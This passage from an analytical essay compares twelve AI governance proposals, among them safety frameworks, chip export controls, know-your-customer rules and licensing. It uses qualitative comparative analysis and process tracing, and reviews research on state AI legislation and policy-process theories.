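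In May, Frazier and Rozenshtein warned that, without an orderly process, the White House would respond to an AI-based attack with whatever it could put together under pressure. The directive against Anthropic partly supports their warning, although it came after Trump had signed the order and responded to a reported flaw, not an attack. The framework was still seven weeks from completion, so officials had a policy but no agreed procedure to follow.

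## The explanations compared across twelve ideas

The history of government testing from 2023 to 2026 shows how one idea fared as circumstances changed. Researchers have to compare several ideas to find out whether cost, voluntary adoption, an institutional host, measurability or timing matters more generally. Twelve ideas are too few to test five possible causes with ordinary statistics, but social scientists have developed methods for small numbers of cases.

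### Methods for small numbers of cases

In a matched pair, a researcher compares two cases that are as similar as possible but ended differently. John Stuart Mill called this the "method of difference" in 1843. If the cases differ in only one other way, that difference is probably part of why the outcomes differed. Real cases nearly always differ in several ways, as California's SB 1047 and SB 53 did.

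Matched pairs are more reliable for ruling out causes, because a factor that two cases share can't explain why they ended differently. The same bureau of the Commerce Department handled chip export controls and the know-your-customer proposal for cloud companies. It adopted the chip controls but never finished the know-your-customer rule, so having a host can't explain the difference. Cost can't explain it either, since the chip controls were much more expensive for industry and were still adopted.

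Following one case over time works like a matched pair, because it compares an idea with the same idea a few years earlier. This holds many things constant, but anything else that changed in those years could also have caused the difference in outcome.

Process tracing looks inside a single case for evidence of how the outcome came about. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera named two useful kinds of evidence:

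- A hoop test is evidence that an explanation must pass. If industry opposition led California to drop audits from SB 53, companies must have been asking for changes before legislators dropped them. Failing this test would sink the explanation, but passing it proves little.
- A smoking-gun test is evidence that would be very unlikely if the explanation were wrong. A legislative committee's statement that the late changes were meant "to address opposition concerns" comes close.

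Bayes' rule puts numbers on this. The odds that an explanation is right, after seeing the evidence, are:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence if right) ÷ P(evidence if wrong)

Suppose you start with even odds that opposition was the reason, and you think the committee would have written such a sentence 60% of the time if it was and 10% if it wasn't. The new odds are 6 to 1, or a probability of about 86%. These inputs are guesses, but writing them down lets other people see where they disagree with you.

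Qualitative comparative analysis (QCA), which the sociologist Charles Ragin introduced in 1987, compares more cases at once. It treats each case as a combination of conditions and identifies which combinations occur with the outcome. It suits AI governance because it allows different combinations to lead to the same outcome, and export controls and safety frameworks succeeded in different ways.

### Consistency and coverage

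A condition is necessary if the outcome never happens without it, and sufficient if the outcome always happens with it. Passage by both houses is necessary for an ordinary bill to become law in California, but it isn't sufficient, because the governor can veto the bill.

Real conditions are rarely perfect, so QCA measures how close they come. Each case gets a score x for the condition and a score y for the outcome, from 0 (no) to 1 (yes). For sufficiency, the two measures are:

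consistency = Σ min(x, y) ÷ Σ x

coverage = Σ min(x, y) ÷ Σ y

Here min(x, y) is the smaller of the two scores, and Σ is the sum over all cases. With yes-or-no scores, consistency is the share of ideas meeting the condition that were successful, and coverage is the share of successful ideas that met it. Researchers often want a consistency of at least 0.75 or 0.8 before they call a condition sufficient.

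The same numbers also test necessity. If every successful idea had a condition, coverage is 1, and the condition may be necessary.

### Scoring the twelve ideas

The scores below are new judgements based on the case histories and don't come from a published dataset. An idea gets a yes in each column under these rules:

- Low cost: the idea would not by itself delay a release, block sales or expose a leading developer or large technology company to large damages.
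- Voluntary: one company could adopt the idea without a new law.
- Host: an existing public body already did the kind of work that the idea requires.
- Measurable: an official could check compliance without judging how safe a model is.
- Window: within a year of the idea's becoming prominent, a British or American government (national or state) was openly preparing measures on frontier models or AI chips.
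- Adopted: the idea is a voluntary practice or a binding rule in December 2026.

| Idea | Low cost | Voluntary | Host | Measurable | Window | Adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier safety frameworks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Incident reporting with whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Government testing before release | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
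| Third-party audits | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Compute thresholds | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Government AI safety institutes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Chip export controls | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Know-your-customer rules for cloud providers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Developer liability | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Licensing | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |
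| A six-month pause | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| A new international agency | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |

Several of these scores are contestable:

- Audits count as low cost because an auditor can't stop a release, although companies fought them.
- Know-your-customer rules count as low cost because they mostly require paperwork, although a strict cloud company might lose customers.
- Compute thresholds cost nothing by themselves. Their real cost depends on the duties that apply above the threshold.
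- Frameworks, incident reports and audits count as having a host because attorneys general already enforce disclosure and reporting laws. No public body was approving AI auditors, however.
- Incident reporting is only partly measurable but counts as a yes.
- Safety institutes and the international agency count as unmeasurable because neither gives officials a defined company duty to check.
- Chip controls get a no for the window. In 2020 Washington was already restricting chip sales to the Chinese company Huawei, so a more generous scorer could give them a yes.

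### Results

| Condition | Ideas with it | Of these, adopted | Consistency | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low cost | 7 | 6 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Voluntary | 5 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Host | 9 | 7 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Measurable | 7 | 6 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Window | 9 | 4 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| Low cost and measurable | 6 | 5 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Low cost or measurable | 8 | 7 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

Seven of the twelve ideas succeeded, so a condition unrelated to adoption would have a consistency of about 0.58. Low cost and measurability have the same consistency as each other, and their scores differ for only two ideas. Safety institutes were cheap but gave officials nothing to measure, while chip controls were expensive but easy to measure. Both ideas succeeded, so neither low cost nor measurability was necessary for success.

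Having a host is the only condition that every successful idea met. But the three ideas without a host were also expensive and unmeasurable, so they could have failed for those reasons instead.

If incident reporting gets an intermediate score of 0.5 for "measurable" instead of 1, it adds 0.5 to the top and bottom of the consistency fraction. Consistency is then 5.5 ÷ 6.5, or 0.85, and coverage is 5.5 ÷ 7, or 0.79.

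All three ideas without an early window succeeded, so the absence of a window has a perfect consistency of 1. This is probably because people forget old proposals that failed, which leaves mostly successes among the old ideas on a hand-picked list, and not because it helps to propose ideas when no government is interested. Another possible reason, from multiple streams theory, is that specialists had more time to prepare these ideas. Counting any window between the proposal and 2026 wouldn't help, because all twelve ideas would then get a yes and the window column couldn't explain any difference between them.

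The most serious problem is the know-your-customer rule, which failed despite having the same five scores as three ideas that succeeded: safety frameworks, incident reporting and government testing. In QCA, this is called a contradictory row, and no combination of the five conditions can resolve it. Researchers usually respond by checking the scores again or looking for a missing condition. "A senior official who wanted to finish the job" could be added as a condition, but it would be untested because it was chosen to fit a single failure.

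### What changes when doubtful scores change

Each row of the next table shows the results after one change to the original scores. The first number in each pair is consistency and the second is coverage.

| Change | Low cost | Measurable | Host |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86, 0.86 | 0.86, 0.86 | 0.78, 1.00 |
| Know-your-customer rules count as adopted | 1.00, 0.88 | 1.00, 0.88 | 0.89, 1.00 |
| Audits count as expensive | 0.83, 0.71 | 0.86, 0.86 | 0.78, 1.00 |
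| Illinois had not passed its audit law | 0.71, 0.83 | 0.71, 0.83 | 0.67, 1.00 |
| Only binding rules count as adopted | 0.57, 0.80 | 0.71, 1.00 | 0.56, 1.00 |

It is debatable whether the November 2026 rule on overseas data centres is close enough to the original idea for know-your-customer rules to count as adopted. That decision alone would remove the contradiction and turn "low cost or measurable" from a fairly good explanation into one with perfect consistency and coverage if the rules were counted as adopted.

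The last row, which counts only binding rules as successes, distinguishes cost from measurability. Safety institutes and government testing drop out. All five remaining successes are measurable, but one of them, chip controls, was expensive. This makes some sense, because a legal duty needs a way to identify violations, while a voluntary programme can manage without one. But the result depends on only two ideas.

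### Limits of the comparison

Five yes-or-no conditions allow 32 combinations, and the twelve ideas cover seven of them. None of the twelve is a cheap idea without a host, for example, or an expensive idea that one company could have adopted alone. We can't use the table to predict what would happen to ideas with the missing combinations.

The conditions also overlap. Every idea that a company could adopt voluntarily was also cheap, measurable and had a host, so the table can't show whether voluntary adoption matters on its own. In *Future Trends in Global AI Governance*, Schiff (2026) similarly describes other features, including centralisation, enforcement and the role of private companies, as "highly entangled", with some combinations more workable or politically feasible than others. If a cheap version of a rule is usually also the easiest to check, more cases will help separate the conditions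 only when some of them break that pattern.

A scorer who knows the outcomes can easily score the cases in a way that fits them. If the seven yes scores for low cost were assigned at random, six or more would land on the seven successful ideas in 36 of the 792 possible arrangements, or about 4.5% of the time. That would be fairly good evidence if the scorer hadn't known which ideas succeeded. A better test would be to have several people score descriptions of the ideas as first proposed, with the outcomes removed, and compare their scores.

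Even trained coders disagree. Pierce, in *Policy Change and the Advocacy Coalition Framework*, reports agreement of at least 80% on every item in a review of 67 studies, and a Cohen's kappa above 0.4. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two coders each say yes 75% of the time, they will agree on 62.5% of cases by chance (0.75² + 0.25²). If they actually agree on 80%, kappa is 0.175 ÷ 0.375, or about 0.47, which researchers usually call moderate. No second coder scored the twelve ideas, so kappa can't be calculated for them.

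More coders would reduce errors, but someone would still have to choose the categories. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) argue in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* that every framework for analysing policy contains value choices, and that these should be "visible, documented, and contestable". Defining low cost by delay, lost sales and damages is one such choice, and it leaves out what companies may lose when outsiders see confidential information.

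Finally, the cases aren't independent. New York and Illinois copied parts of California's law, and a single bill can contain several of the ideas. SB 53 put safety frameworks, a compute threshold and incident reporting into law at once, so three of the seven successes partly reflect one decision. If those three count as a single case, consistency and coverage fall from 0.86 to 0.80 for both low cost and measurability.

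### State AI bills from 2018 to 2022

Larger studies avoid some of these problems. *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024) used a database of 181 AI-related bills from American state legislatures between 2018 and 2022. The states enacted 27 of them, or 15%. A later count by Virginia Commonwealth University found nearly 900 bills between 2019 and 2024, of which 142, or about 16%, passed. Of the twelve ideas, 58% succeeded. These rates aren't directly comparable, because one idea can appear in many bills, but the gap suggests that a hand-picked list makes success look much more common than it is.

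Parinandi and colleagues used event history analysis, which studies both whether and when something happens. In their main model, each state has one entry per year. The outcome is 0 until the state adopts its first AI law and 1 in the year of adoption, after which the state leaves the data. A regression estimates which conditions make adoption more likely in a given year.

States were less likely to adopt an AI law when unemployment or inflation was higher. Parinandi and colleagues suspect that legislators feared voters would blame them for promoting a technology that destroys jobs. States with larger economies and states where Democrats controlled the whole government were more likely to adopt one, but the evidence for both was weaker (p < 0.10). The governor's party, the legislature's average ideology and Donald Trump's share of the vote had no significant effect.

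The economic results should be read with some caution. Inflation is measured nationally, so every state has the same figure in a given year, and the study has only a handful of values. Unemployment rose sharply in 2020, when the pandemic also disrupted legislative sessions. The model controls for a steady trend over time, but one unusual year could still influence the result.

The researchers also examined more than 1,700 votes by individual legislators on the final passage of AI bills. They separated bills that protect consumers, such as those limiting discriminatory algorithms, from other bills, which mostly promoted economic development. Republicans were about 16 percentage points less likely than Democrats to support consumer protection bills (84% compared with 99.8%). On the other bills, neither party nor ideology had a clear effect.

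These votes probably understate the conflict, because leaders seldom hold a final vote on a bill they expect to fail. The same kind of selection might explain why higher unemployment and inflation went with more yes votes in some of the models, although they made adoption less likely. Perhaps only the most popular AI bills reached a vote in years when the economy was weak.

Voting on AI also became more partisan over the period, and did so faster than voting on other subjects. This agrees with the case studies by Jacobson and colleagues, who found that early bipartisanship narrowed as bills became more demanding. The two studies used different methods but covered many of the same years and some of the same laws, so they aren't fully independent.

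Parinandi and colleagues didn't score bills for cost, measurability or a host, so their results don't directly test the five conditions. But they found two factors that the table of twelve ideas leaves out, the state of the economy and the party in power. A bill to regulate employers' algorithms could score the same on all five conditions in two states but pass only in the one that Democrats control.

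The study found no sign that states followed their geographical or ideological neighbours. Asked about this in an interview with Grossmann (2025), *Making AI policy*, Parinandi said that the usual test for copying is imperfect, because two states may work on the same problem at the same time, and predicted more copying in the years ahead. That prediction came true with the frontier AI laws of 2025 and 2026. A test based on shared borders would still have missed this copying, because California, New York and Illinois don't border each other.

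Parinandi also warned that the study was already dated because its data ended in 2022. It therefore offers little evidence about frontier models. A researcher could now score the hundreds of later bills on the five conditions. This would fill many of the empty combinations and include far more failures.

### How often the theories pass their tests

Burstein (2019), in *Testing Theories about Advocacy and Public Policy*, reviewed every test of theories about advocates' influence on policy published in 25 major journals between 2000 and 2018. The articles tested 19 theories, whose predictions matched the data just over half the time. The articles rarely tested competing theories against each other. Most of the theories concern interest groups and social movements, so this figure isn't a success rate for the three theories of the policy process. It is still a good reason to distrust a small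 table in which almost every case fits the theories.

No comparable rate exists for multiple streams theory, partly because researchers can use it without testing any hypothesis. A short account of the three streams is often enough for a publishable case study. Cairney and Jones (2016), in *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach*, credit Kingdon's work with influencing later theories, including punctuated equilibrium, and with starting a large literature of its own. A theory can do both even if its predictions are seldom right. Some researchers do test the theory, as DeLeo and Chow (2024) do in *Testing the Multiple Streams Framework in US State Legislatures*.

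Punctuated equilibrium theory has strong evidence from budgets, but studies of particular policies tend to use only parts of it. In their systematic review, *What Is Known about Punctuated Equilibrium Theory*, Kuhlmann and van der Heijden concluded that researchers apply the theory selectively more often than not. This makes it hard to refute, because a researcher who finds a new policy image but no long period of stability can write about the image without mentioning that the stability was missing.

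Pierce, Peterson and colleagues (2017), in *There and Back Again*, found 161 applications of the advocacy coalition framework from 2007 to 2014. An earlier review had found 80 in the previous two decades. A narrower review, *Policy Change*, examined 148 policy processes in 67 articles from the same eight years and found that researchers often identified several paths to change. The framework holds that at least one such path is necessary for major change. Finding a path where major change occurred is a weak test of this claim, because a period of several years nearly always contains an election, an economic shock or some other event that a researcher could call a path. A stronger test would also count how often these events occurred when policy stayed the same.

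### What each theory adds and forbids

A theory is easier to test if it rules out some outcomes. The table shows what each theory adds to the five conditions and what evidence would count against it.

| Theory | What it adds | What it would forbid | A difficult case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple streams | People who join a proposal to a problem and a political opening | On a strict reading, adoption of a proposal that nobody had prepared | Compute thresholds, which became binding with little public preparation |
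| Punctuated equilibrium | The policy image, and rules that make change difficult | A large set of policy changes that are mostly moderate; nothing about a single idea | The EU's Digital Omnibus, a moderate adjustment |
| Advocacy coalitions | Which group holds power, and which beliefs its members will give up | A change to a programme's core while its founders hold power, unless a higher government imposes it | Colorado's replacement of its AI Act |

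Modern supporters of multiple streams theory mostly claim that a window, a ready proposal and a policy entrepreneur make change more likely. One surprising case can't refute a claim about likelihood, so many of them would consider the strict reading in the table too harsh.

The advocacy coalition framework makes the clearest prediction about individual laws, but researchers need to define what it means for a coalition to be "in power". *Advocacy Coalitions, Power and Policy Change* (Policy & Politics, 2023) proposes looking at veto players, the people or bodies whose agreement a change requires. In Colorado, supporters of the original AI Act could have kept it with a majority in either house or a governor willing to veto its replacement. The framework would be consistent with the replacement if supporters had lost both houses and the governor's backing by 2026. Researchers could check this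 from legislators' statements and votes before the replacement.

The theories also suggest different reasons why the know-your-customer rule failed, which the five conditions can't explain. Under multiple streams theory, the reason would be the lack of a policy entrepreneur, since Microsoft had promoted the idea but then asked for a narrower rule. On the advocacy coalition account, the rule's supporters lost control of the Commerce Department in January 2025, but Biden's officials had already had almost a year to finish it. Under punctuated equilibrium theory, the main reason would be the new image of AI as a race with China, which fits the return of customer checks in a form aimed mainly at Chinese companies.

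The department's internal records could help decide between these accounts. If officials had a final rule ready in late 2024 and their successors shelved it, the change of government was probably decisive. If nobody had worked on it since the public comments arrived, the rule had lost its sponsor before Trump took office.
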